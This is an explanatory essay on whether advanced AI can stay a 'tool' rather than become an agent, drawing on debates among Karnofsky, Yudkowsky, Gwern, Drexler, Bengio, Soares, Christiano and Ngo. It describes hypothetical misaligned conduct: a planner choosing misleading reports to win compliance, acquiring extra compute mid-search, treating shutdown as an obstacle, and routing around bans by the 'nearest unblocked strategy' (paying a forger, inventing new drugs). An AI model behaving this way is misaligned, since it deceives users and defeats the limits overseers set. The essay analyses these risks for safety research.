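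Five days before he sent this code, Karnofsky had sketched an even more limited program. Its two lines predicted the result of one hypothetical action and printed the prediction. A person using that program has to think of all the options and compare them. The later program generates and compares the options itself, so it does most of the choosing even though it still only outputs a report.

### Two distinctions

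Google Maps differs in two ways from a computer that makes diamond by any available method. It reports a route instead of carrying it out, and it searches a narrow set of options. A system can have either of these properties without the other.

| | Reports its result | Acts on its result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow option set | A route planner lists towns along existing roads. A driver decides whether to go. | A factory controller sets the heater's power every second or so. Nobody approves each change. |
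| Wide option set | A planner that advises on anything might suggest a loan, a lawsuit or a new kind of diamond press. A person decides whether to follow the advice. | An autonomous general agent might take out the loan, file the lawsuit and order the press. |

Google Maps is harmless, but it both uses fixed methods and reports a plan rather than carrying it out, so the example doesn't show which property makes it harmless. Karnofsky credited the reporting, while the commenter who used the same example to defend Soares's diamond benchmark credited the fixed methods. The factory controller could damage the reactor but could not buy another one. It is safe enough for ordinary use even though it acts without approval, which helps to separate the two explanations.

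Karnofsky also argued that advanced AI would probably be a tool because most software is. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and factory robots move, all without first proposing the action to a person. These systems belong with the factory controller in the table.

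Karnofsky proposed a planner that advises on anything. Tallinn suspected that the idea sounded safe only because the examples were narrow. He thought the program would either be well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or be a general question-answerer that Karnofsky had imagined only in a narrow domain. Karnofsky replied that he did not think of it as necessarily narrow. He also did not think it would be safe for everyone to use, since a greedy user could ask it how to take over the world. He claimed that the danger would come from the user's goals, not from any goal of the program's.

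### Four parts that nobody had specified

Yudkowsky called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. He accepted that it might be the best design, but he thought building it would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because the two would be far more similar in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. The code depends on four parts that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: a way to understand what the user wants, a world model, a method of finding good plans without trying every possible one, and a way to explain the result.

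The code tries every action, but even Google Maps can't try every route. Yudkowsky said he would begin with A*, the search method that Baritone adapts, and move to a faster version called weighted A* if necessary. Weighted A* guarantees only that its route is within a chosen factor of the best. If the factor is 1.5 and the shortest route is 9, any route up to 13.5 is acceptable, so the program might return A–D–B at 11. The details of the algorithm determine which acceptable route it returns. Yudkowsky expected the answers of a planner that advises on anything to depend similarly on which plans its algorithm can easily generate, as well as on what the user asked for.

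He also doubted that such a planner could work by running a human method of prediction on faster hardware. Nobody solves a Rubik's Cube in 20 moves by ordinary human planning. By his account, researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that improved on their work would have to do original research and write its own programs, which already makes it very different from a route planner.

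Karnofsky was relying on the last line, which reports the plan, for safety. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess program Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. An obvious remedy, adding "the user should understand the plan" to the objective, would make the program select its explanation based on how it would affect the reader.

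Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports a prediction that the patient will soon die, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The prediction comes true, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the program by the outcome instead of the accuracy of its report could also fail, because a false statement might lead the user to an outcome that scores better.

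This problem affects some tools more than others. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes searching for a plan from searching for something to say. Suppose plan X would make 1,000 paperclips but is so unpleasant that the user would refuse it, while plan Y would make 500 and the user would agree to it.

| Text that the program could display | Paperclips if the user carries out the plan | Paperclips after the user reads the text |
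|---|---|---|
| An honest account of X | 1,000 | 0 |
| An honest account of Y | 500 | 500 |
| A misleading account of X | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a program ranks plans by what would happen if the user carried them out, disguising a plan doesn't raise its rank. A program that instead ranks texts by what happens after the user reads them will choose a misleading account if that account ranks highest. Karnofsky's code is of the first kind, as long as the reporting function follows fixed rules and doesn't itself search for a persuasive report. The user may still fail to notice how a plan would work out in practice, but the program won't have chosen the plan for hiding it.

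### Which effects should a report mention?

In the comments, Karnofsky restated his proposal in terms of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy and print it by fixed rules. People would examine the policy, using tools to ask about its effects, and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. They would then carry out the policy by other means.

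Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes its predictions by combining an enormous range of programs, and nothing indicates which parts of them stand for atoms, people or anything else. Even a program that people could read would need a way to select which effects to report. He imagined a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. Unless the program has information that people value music, its report may leave out the loss. A report that listed every change to every file would be too long to read. A useful summary has to pick out the effects that people care about, so the program needs some information about human values even to describe a plan well.

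Karnofsky replied that ordinary software has repeatedly overcome such problems. Google Maps, for example, works from limited inputs, and its raw calculations would be meaningless to a person who saw them. Yet it predicts journeys well and shows them on a map that anyone can follow. Developers achieved this by building programs, looking at the output and improving both, and he saw no reason this should stop working for general AI.

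Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep choosing a different set of past cases to compare AI with. His own comparison was the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, and asked for detailed examples of software where his approach had failed.

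Neither comparison is conclusive, but the route map shows why Google Maps is easy to read. Every plan it can return is a route along roads, so its designers could choose one display that suits them all. Drivers also already know which effects of a journey matter to them. A planner with a wide range of options might return a route, a contract or a molecule. No single display would suit all of these, and the user may not know which effects to ask about.

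### Plans that the user did not foresee

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a tool can produce dangerous plans even if it never carries them out. To solve hard problems, the tool has to search a wide range of possible solutions, and a powerful enough search can find one that meets the user's criteria in a way the user never imagined and would not want. Weak software finds solutions close to the familiar ones. The dangerously "creative" plans appear only as the software becomes more capable, so years of harmless results would not prove that the next one will be harmless.

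For example, a factory owner might ask for the cheapest way to restart diamond production after the methane supplier goes bankrupt. A program that can consider only three other suppliers will name one of them. A program that can consider anything might propose forging the safety certificate for a cheaper gas, because its options include forgery and its objective is only to minimize cost. The route planner included the bridge for the same reason, once it was on the map and cheap enough. The program could still propose the forgery even if it had no ability to carry it out.

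Reporting a plan gives the owner a chance to refuse it, but only if the summary reveals the forgery. *Tools versus agents*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a disastrous plan would probably look more like a list of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send, or even a series of commands to type, than like "kill all humans". The user would depend on the program's summary to judge it. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* expressed the same worry in a joke in which the user asks for peace on Earth, the tool invites the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets can be heard.

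Bostrom also worried that a program could act during the search itself, before it reports anything. While planning how to solve a problem, it may find that more computing power would help, and some part of it may be able to act on that discovery. Karnofsky had tried to exclude this by giving the tool a fixed set of data. If more data would help, the tool could recommend collecting it and explain why, and a person would decide. That works if the report really is the only output, which depends on the whole computer system rather than the last line of the program.

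### Why people turn tools into agents

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but in 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that Google Maps would drive a car only if someone connected the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people would usually give in to this temptation. Users of Google Maps want directions only so that they can get to their destination. A person who has to approve each step also slows the system down, and this delay matters more as the software gets faster. Suppose a trading program takes one second to find a trade and a person takes one second to approve it. Making the program ten times as fast reduces the total only from 2 seconds to 1.1, but removing the person as well reduces it to 0.1. The trading firm Knight Capital suffered heavy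 losses when its automated trading went wrong. Gwern wasn't surprised, because no firm in that business could have many people checking trades and stay profitable.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing and people chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person who can no longer judge the suggestions may approve all of them, and the tool then works much like an agent that acts after a delay.

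Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A program that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to spend on a problem. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by only reporting, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. As noted earlier, adding options never makes the best available result worse. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Performance here is also measured by the agent's own objective, and its users may have rejected an option that scores higher by that objective.

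In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong considered a tool that has to find the best plan within its user's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable one, so the best plan it can recommend may be to let it run as an agent.

The spread of AI agents by 2026 largely supports Gwern's forecast about what people would build. AI companies sell agents that browse the web, edit files and run the code they write. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same reasons as Gwern, that agents make business sense and users want them. Often the change from tool to agent has been almost as small as in Karnofsky's code. For example, a language model may write commands for a person to copy into a terminal until a developer connects it to the terminal so that the commands run immediately.

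The evidence for the claim about intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing the data or acting on anything. Training by trial and error has since improved their performance on long tasks, as Gwern would expect, but it built on the ability they already had. Gwern had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

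Many coding agents still ask their users for permission before running certain commands, though users can turn these requests off. Which column of the table such an agent belongs in depends on that setting. In practice, approving every request without reading it has the same effect as turning the requests off.

### General ability from many services

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI would become superhuman but questioned whether it would take the form of a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a collection of *services*, each of which does a bounded task. A translation service, for example, could become far better than any human translator without making plans about anything else. When people need something new, other services help them develop a service for it. The whole collection could then learn to do almost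 anything, even though the service that translates is separate from the ones that develop it.

In the table's terms, Drexler hoped to get the benefits of a wide option set from many narrow ones. He expected people to remain involved in AI research, applying what the services discovered. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he thought automating all of the research was possible in theory but would be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

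The main objection is that someone can join the services together. One service might devise plans, another write messages and a third make payments. If a program passes work between them without a person's approval, their combined options include hiring people to carry out a plan that no single service could have completed. Gwern's argument about speed gives companies a reason to do this. AI companies have also made joining services easier by putting much of their effort since 2019 into general models that can translate, write code and give advice. That doesn't refute Drexler, because he was describing functions rather than how programmers implement them, and one large model can supply many bounded services.

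According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler assumed that somebody would eventually build a self-improving general agent, and hoped that by then people would have superhuman services to detect and contain it. His proposal therefore depends on those services being ready before the agent is. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

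### A predictor that proposes nothing

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues revived the case for AI that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI is closer to Karnofsky's two-line program than to his loop, because it predicts what would follow from an action without having to search for the best one.

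The system would consider several theories when the data didn't show which was correct. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a theory that a new chemical process is harmless, and 0.1 to a theory that the process has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It would then estimate the probability of an explosion as 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it as zero.

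Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to help human scientists, and also as a guardrail for agents that other people build. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. With a limit of 1%, it would block the chemical process. The system would still need a definition of harm, as Yudkowsky's example of the overwritten music shows, because even an accurate forecast of every file on a computer doesn't indicate which losses matter.

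The main objection to Scientist AI is the one Tallinn raised with his master function. Anyone who has an excellent predictor can write a loop that proposes actions, gets the predictor's forecast for each and carries out the one with the best forecast. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would be an agent, and better predictions would make it more capable. Bengio's design could remove the danger that a system trained to answer questions secretly pursues something else, but it can't prevent the predictor's owners, or anyone who copies it, from adding the loop.

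## Whether reliable success requires finding new methods

The commenter who compared Soares's diamond-making computer to Google Maps assumed that a programmer who wants some result can always write "do X using these methods". The opposing argument is that for hard results no list of methods is long enough. It has three premises:

1. To achieve a hard outcome reliably in an open world, a system has to overcome obstacles that its designers did not foresee.
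2. To overcome those obstacles, it has to generate new methods and choose among them by their predicted results.
3. A system that does this will also consider methods that its designers would reject.

An open world is like Arbital's rich domains in that nobody can list in advance everything that might affect the outcome. If all three premises are true, anyone who gets a computer to reliably achieve a hard outcome has also built something that considers plans they would never approve. Premises 1 and 2 are about what it takes to succeed at all, whereas premise 3 depends partly on how well people can restrict a capable system.

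### A blender that fetches its own apples

Soares argued for premise 1 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Long-horizon tasks take many steps over a long time. His examples were new large-scale engineering projects and a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Some people had said that language models turned out not to want anything much, and that researchers who had expected AI to behave like an agent should admit their mistake. Soares replied that the language models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting much.

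He used "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

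Long tasks in a large and partly unseen world bring surprises. A system that changes its target at each surprise won't reach its original one. Soares concluded that a system that does reach it has probably become a "robust generalist wrench-remover", good at noticing that something has gone wrong and finding another way to proceed.

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a project goes to plan 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the project. A project of 10 steps then succeeds 90% of the time, but one of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the system can repair nine failures out of ten, these success rates rise to 99% and 90%. Language models may need recovery even more than this suggests. Researchers found that the models' error rate per step rose over the course of long tasks, perhaps because the models were continuing a text that already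 contained their own mistakes.

However, a program can recover from some failures by a fixed method, such as retrying a failed download. Premise 1 therefore also requires that many of the failures be of kinds nobody foresaw, and Soares didn't estimate how many are. He called his own point vague and almost a tautology. His main evidence was that humans, who are good at long tasks, have goals such as eating a good meal and keep finding new ways to pursue them, even after hunting a prey animal to extinction.

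Soares added that a system's eventual goal probably won't be the one its developers trained it towards, and that the system may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He acknowledged that he had even less argument for the first claim. Premise 1 doesn't depend on either claim.

A later reviewer of Soares's post found its central point correct but obvious. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't work hard at long-term goals of their own, while investors are disappointed that no AI can found and run a company. The reviewer thought both groups were reacting to the same fact, so an AI that satisfied the investors would be bad news for the people who worry. But the reviewer saw three possible ways to avoid disaster. An AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish its task. Developers might design its wants so that treachery never appeals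 to it. Or people might keep humans in the loop and not build AI that completes long tasks alone. The first two are answers to premise 3. The third accepts premises 1 and 2 and gives up some reliability.

### Making the world less open

Engineers have an older answer to premise 1, which is to change the program's environment instead of the program. For example, the chamber of a diamond reactor keeps out air and dust and lets in only a few gases, so a controller can grow diamond by monitoring a few quantities. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that assembly lines, industrial standards, control systems and robots had automated long tasks well before language models did. Autopilots can fly for increasingly long periods in a growing range of situations, but people don't take this as a sign that they are becoming agents. The commenter asked why it should be different when language models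 do longer tasks.

A task's length in hours is, by itself, a poor guide to how many surprises it will involve. A controller that holds a temperature for a year performs a very long task with few surprises, while a buyer who has one afternoon to replace a bankrupt supplier may face several.

The engineer who proposed building a diamond plant through a series of small jobs applied the same idea to the work itself, since each job has a clear result that somebody can check. Another participant in that discussion accepted that some jobs will go wrong, as industrial equipment already does, and proposed limiting the damage with fences around the robots and timers that shut a controller down. The jobs in the table come from the engineer's proposal, with a possible surprise added to each.

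| Job for the computer | What people settle beforehand | A possible surprise | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the layout of the plant | The site, the machines and the required output | The ground can't bear the weight of the presses | An engineer, who changes the requirements |
| Order the equipment | The budget, the payment details and the approved suppliers | The only supplier of a valve has stopped making it | A buyer, who finds a substitute |
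| Compare the day's construction with the plans | The drawings and the tolerances | The builders have hit an old gas pipe | The site manager, who calls the gas company |
| Take the diamonds out of a machine and clean it | The movements of the robot arm | A stone has fused to its holder | A technician, who works out how to free it |

The computer can do every job in the first column with an option set that somebody has limited in advance, because the last column has a person standing ready. The plant as a whole does overcome unforeseen obstacles by finding new methods, but people find them. The engineer has shown that the computer doesn't have to handle the unforeseen step, though something in the plant still does.

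How often that step is needed depends on how reliable the plant has to be. Suppose its output depends on 20 outside conditions, such as the power supply and the law on industrial gases, and each has a 99% chance of holding for the whole year. The chance that all 20 hold is 82%. If the designers think of 15 of them and provide a perfect backup for each, the chance of an uninterrupted year rises to 95%. Fixed methods and an engineer to restart the plant are enough for an owner who can accept a stoppage about every 20 years, but an owner who wants 99.9% also needs a way to respond when one of the five conditions that nobody thought of fails.

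Premise 1 is therefore false of diamond production as companies practise it, but true of the diamond-making computer that Soares described, which is supposed to manage without them. People also can't divide some tasks up in advance. The defender of MIRI's approach who agreed with the engineer about small jobs warned that time may be short and that developers may not fully understand parts of the task when they start. Anyone building a plant of a familiar design can list the jobs on the first day, but inventing a new process consists mostly of working out what the jobs are.

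### How long the rule book would have to be

Premise 2 came up in a written conversation in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, moderated by Soares. Yudkowsky described the hard problems he had in mind as searches for something that will lead to a high-scoring result in the world, which is how a consequentialist chooses. Ngo had suggested that a mind might be built around rules, such as obedience, as naturally as around a goal. Yudkowsky asked why, if so, books of regulations work so much worse than people do.

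His own answer was that when people don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly, they do the reasoning themselves and give the official their conclusions as rules. This works only for situations the rule writers can foresee. Because the world is complicated, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. To do as well as a mind that observes the world, models it and plans, a rule book would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you see this, do that".

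Soares has made the same point about laboratory research, in a comment that one of his supporters quoted under the 2023 post. Suppose a biologist plans 30 experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and wants to write down in advance what to do in every case. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences of results, more than a billion. A biologist who thinks after each result has to deal with only the 30 results that occur. Some results will also show that the biologist was thinking about the problem in the wrong terms, and nobody can write instructions in terms they haven't thought of yet.

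This is a good argument against writing down every response in advance. But Premise 2 is the stronger claim that a system has to choose new methods by their predicted results, and Arbital's pseudoconsequentialists are exceptions to it. The temperature controller copes with unlisted disturbances because the same remedy works for all of them, and natural selection finds new methods through slow, wasteful trial and error.

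Premise 2 holds for obstacles that lie between these exceptions, where no existing remedy works and real trials are too slow or too expensive. One example is the puzzle of using scissors to cut a hole in a sheet of paper big enough to climb through. Most people who haven't heard it before have no procedure to recall, so they picture various cuts and reject the ones that wouldn't work. A factory owner whose supplier has gone bankrupt is in a similar position, but each failed attempt costs more.

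### Ngo's doubts

Ngo agreed that at some level of ability an AI would need the kind of problem-solving that leads it to pursue goals in the world, but he doubted that this level was close to human intelligence. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, could do a fair amount of reasoning without acting much like an agent. He thought an AI might come to understand the world far better than people do while remaining much less inclined to act on it.

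Ngo also distrusted the comparison with humans. People evolved in environments where they had to move around and survive, and their genes pass on so little knowledge that each person has to learn nearly everything. Both facts favour minds that can pursue goals in unfamiliar surroundings. An AI that learns by proving theorems is under neither pressure, so Ngo expected it could become far better than any human mathematician without having goals about anything outside mathematics.

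Yudkowsky replied by analogy that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but needs fresh training to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought that people overestimate how separate abilities are when they don't know what those abilities have in common. Human mathematicians, for example, pursue goals all the time, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones. Ngo answered that ignorance can also lead people to lump together abilities that are really separate. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything that can hear can also see.

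Yudkowsky conceded that a system could plausibly prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge stock of shallow patterns with a very wide search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Science seemed to him much harder to do this way, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and search for experiments that will distinguish between them. Ngo saw this as a matter of degree, because reading a file of results from a particle collider is very different from running a laboratory. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analysed data it had not helped produce would lack an important feature of an active scientist.

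These concessions are more useful than the general dispute, which stalled. Yudkowsky said several times that he had never found a way to convey the deep pattern he saw behind different abilities, and that people might need to work through exercises to see it. That may be true, but it leaves other people with little to check. The points the two agreed on can be described quite well in terms of search. A system may get very far without a model of the world when its options are steps in a proof and a machine can check the result. Premise 2 is much harder to avoid when the task includes finding out how the world will respond, as in designing experiments or replacing a supplier.

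### Finding a way round without wanting to get there

Paul Christiano disagreed with Soares about when an AI wants something. He argued that an AI could be good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. He proposed asking the same AI how to produce the most Y. If it answers that question just as well, it may just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

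For example, the owner of a diamond plant might ask a language model how to restart production after the plant's methane supplier goes bankrupt. The model suggests three other suppliers. When the owner replies that none of them can deliver before spring, the model suggests renting a gas purifier. In Soares's behaviourist sense, the conversation as a whole keeps returning to the goal of producing diamond despite the obstacles. But an hour later, the same model may help a rival who asks how to drive that plant out of business.

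Christiano objected that Soares had used "want" in two senses. Language models in 2023 already made new suggestions in response to obstacles, so by Soares's definition they already wanted things, and it was unclear why he had written that they didn't. Arguments about the danger of AI need a stronger sense, in which the system has aims that its users can't set with a prompt or discover by testing. Soares had called success at long tasks without wanting "a contradiction", or at least an extreme surprise, which Christiano thought looked badly wrong. Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want something, probably their training reward or something that usually goes with it, but he didn't think long tasks had much to do with it.

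In the notation for a search, the model supplies the options A and the predictions M, and whoever writes the prompt supplies the objective U. Premise 2 is about generating options and predicting results, and a model that suggests a gas purifier does both, so Christiano's reply does not refute premise 2. The reply does show that "this system has a goal of its own" does not follow from "this system can find new methods", an inference that is easy to make without noticing.

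Several people in the thread discussed whether the distinction would last. One imagined an AI that works on a six-month objective while a person reviews each hour's actions and rates how promising they look. The AI might learn to take actions that a reviewer would approve of, without caring about the objective. This commenter compared the AI to a company, which can carry out long plans through employees who think no further than their next task. Somebody objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. Another participant agreed with Christiano that a system whose wants people can read and control would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting things.

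The answer also depends on what one counts as part of the system. As with Karnofsky's tool, the model by itself may have no goal, while a loop that carries out its answers pursues whatever goal the prompt gives.

### A machine for executing research projects

Even a system that finds new ways to reach a goal might do so only within one kind of work. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, considers an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. Such an AI would have to set objectives, break them into parts, test its ideas and change its plans. Matt, one of the two participants, suggested that it could still be a "research-project-executing machine". It would look for ways to finish the project with the computers it had been given, but would see no reason to break into a server to get more computing power, even if it knew how.

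Matt thought an AI could succeed reliably by learning human tactics and combining them in new ways, without ever searching through everything it knew. How much a system knows would then be separate from how much of that knowledge it uses to pursue goals. The same system might look many moves ahead in chess but repeat jokes it had heard without considering their effect. A system can also become more capable without searching more widely. For example, a chess program plays better with more accurate estimates of how good each position is, even if its search method stays the same.

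The other participant replied that research requires the habit of noticing what one doesn't know, finding it out and using it in the plan. An AI that could do original research would have practised this in thousands of settings, so it would be strange if the habit failed only when what it didn't know was how to get more computing power. The participant claimed they could find, in any really original six-month project, more than ten parts that were further from the AI's training than getting extra processors.

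Matt couldn't refute the claim and said he needed to think about it. But both recognised that it relies on a notion of distance from the training data that neither could define. The dialogue supports premise 2 reasonably well for research. The methods an AI can find have to go beyond the ones its designers listed, but nobody has shown that they have to extend to every field the AI knows about.

### The predictions of 2023, seen from 2026

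One commenter on Soares's post found its reasoning unconvincing and asked him for predictions that could prove it wrong. The commenter predicted that AI systems would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without being generally goal-directed across situations. The commenter was 70% confident that by 1 December 2025 an AI would be able to write novels that did at least as well in a blind comparison as a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the commenter saw an 85% chance that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, which makes the combined probability about 60%.

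The bet's date has passed, but there is no agreed way to settle half of it. A blind test could decide the part about novels, but nobody in the thread could say how to measure whether a system is tool-like. One reply called that question almost the whole disagreement. The commenter suggested asking several AI researchers to rate how much the system behaves as if it wants things, which would at least produce an answer.

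Soares's position was also hard to test. Christiano asked for a task that AI couldn't do before it began to want things, and worried that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. A supporter answered with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Developers would train a model only on text up to 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should aim for. The model would pass if it came up with the indirect ways of specifying goals that researchers devised later. Passing would show highly original thought, but a model could fail completely and still be very persistent about fixing a program.

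As of 2026, AI agents work for hours on programming projects, and they often try another approach when one fails. This fits Soares's claim that success at long tasks and wanting-like behaviour appear together, but it fits Christiano's view about as well, because the user's instructions still determine the goal in ordinary use, and the same model will work towards a different goal in the next session. AI has also become very good at mathematics, as Ngo expected, but the strongest systems are general models that can also run as agents, so they don't show what a mind that knew only mathematics would be like.

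The thread was less accurate about where agency would come from. The commenter who offered the bet expected most of it to come from the program around the model, which would tell the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the results. Another participant argued that there was little reason to fear hidden aims as long as people wrote that program and could read the model's intermediate goals in its written reasoning, but that this would change if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers have since used a great deal of reinforcement learning to improve models at long tasks. A 2026 agent's persistence therefore comes partly from the model itself, rather than entirely from instructions that people wrote and can simply read.

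### A short test of adaptability

If premise 1 is right, systems that adapt well to surprises should also do better at long and complicated tasks. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for such a link in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They guessed that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before the ability to do long tasks without help, and wrote programs that generate simple tests of each. They then compared AI agents' scores on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, which asks a system to fix real faults in software projects.

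Scores on a simple test of adaptability, which the researchers adapted from developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench scores at r = 0.95. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests takes only about ten steps, but agents' scores on it closely tracked their scores on many tests that take hundreds.

A correlation of 0.95 means a straight line through the adaptability scores accounts for about 90% of the variation in the coding scores (0.95² ≈ 0.90). That is a close match for such a small test, but Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their method predicted agents' SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars, and they want to try it on more models and tests. They also tried several tests, and the highest of several correlations tends to be lower on new data.

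Even a firm correlation would not show that adaptability makes the agents succeed. Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything, so two unrelated skills can improve together. Comparing models with similar general ability but different adaptability would be stronger evidence, as would making one model more adaptable and seeing whether its coding improved. SWE-bench also has a weakness for this purpose, because a model that remembers a solution doesn't have to adapt. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

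## Whether a capable system can be held to given methods

Designers may be able to keep a system away from bad methods even if they can't list every method it will need. The third premise of the argument about reliable success casts doubt on this. According to that premise, a system that can find new methods will also consider methods its designers would reject.

As a description of search, the premise is hard to deny. The example of the forged safety certificate showed that nothing in a search marks a plan as unacceptable unless the designers add the mark. But considering a plan does no harm by itself. What matters is whether designers can stop the system from choosing it, and they have three ways to make a program "do X using these methods":

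1. Omission: they leave other methods out of the option set, so the program can't choose them.
2. Prohibition: the program can still consider other methods, but a rule rejects them or a penalty lowers their score.
3. Training on an approved process: they reward the program for taking steps that people approve of, instead of for the final result.

The route planner is harmless because building bridges is not among the options it searches. Its code contains no rule against bridges, and nobody trained it to prefer roads. This omission is a strong guarantee because a better search doesn't weaken it. With a thousand times the computing power, the planner would still return a route along the roads on its map. A penalty is a weaker guarantee, since the planner returned a bridge with a construction charge of 1,000 after both roads had closed.

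Omission is harder to apply to a general agent, whose usefulness depends on steps that serve many purposes. Developers can withhold a bank account or an internet connection, but removing an agent's access to email stops it from ordering methane as well as from sending a forged certificate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that mainly proposes a training method, gives two examples of limits on actions. Developers can confine an agent that manages a data centre to a range of safe settings and let it act freely there, or prevent an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. Such limits work well when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given outcome. In the real world there are usually many ways, so developers of general agents also have to rely on prohibition and training. A written instruction such as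 "don't forge documents" is also a prohibition, but an agent might disobey it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a system that makes diamonds has three plans for replacing a bankrupt gas supplier. The approved plan, buying from a listed supplier, yields 100 diamonds. A forbidden plan, forging a certificate for a cheaper gas, yields 180. A close variant of this, paying a contractor who will forge the certificate, yields 175 after the contractor's fee. The system's objective is the number of diamonds minus any penalty.

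| What the designers do | Listed supplier | Forge the certificate | Pay a forger | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 180 | 175 | Forge |
| Ban forging by the system | 100 | – | 175 | Pay a forger |
| Subtract 50 for forging by the system | 100 | 130 | 175 | Pay a forger |
| Subtract 50 for either kind of forgery | 100 | 130 | 125 | Forge |
| Subtract 100 for either kind of forgery | 100 | 80 | 75 | Listed supplier |
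| Allow only listed suppliers | 100 | – | – | Listed supplier |

The ban leaves the system with only 5 fewer diamonds and hardly changes what it does. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this problem its name. A ban removes one plan, but similar plans usually score well for the same reason, which here is the cheap gas. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a behaviour designers need to ban was probably high-scoring in the first place.

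Arbital illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, and when they penalise every drug on the official list, it considers inventing a new one. They penalise giving people drugs by force, and it plans to pay humans to do it. Eventually it goes back to helping with the garbage and the problem seems solved, until it becomes capable enough to consider altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. Each patch works for the options the AI has at the time, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch will still work once the AI has more options.

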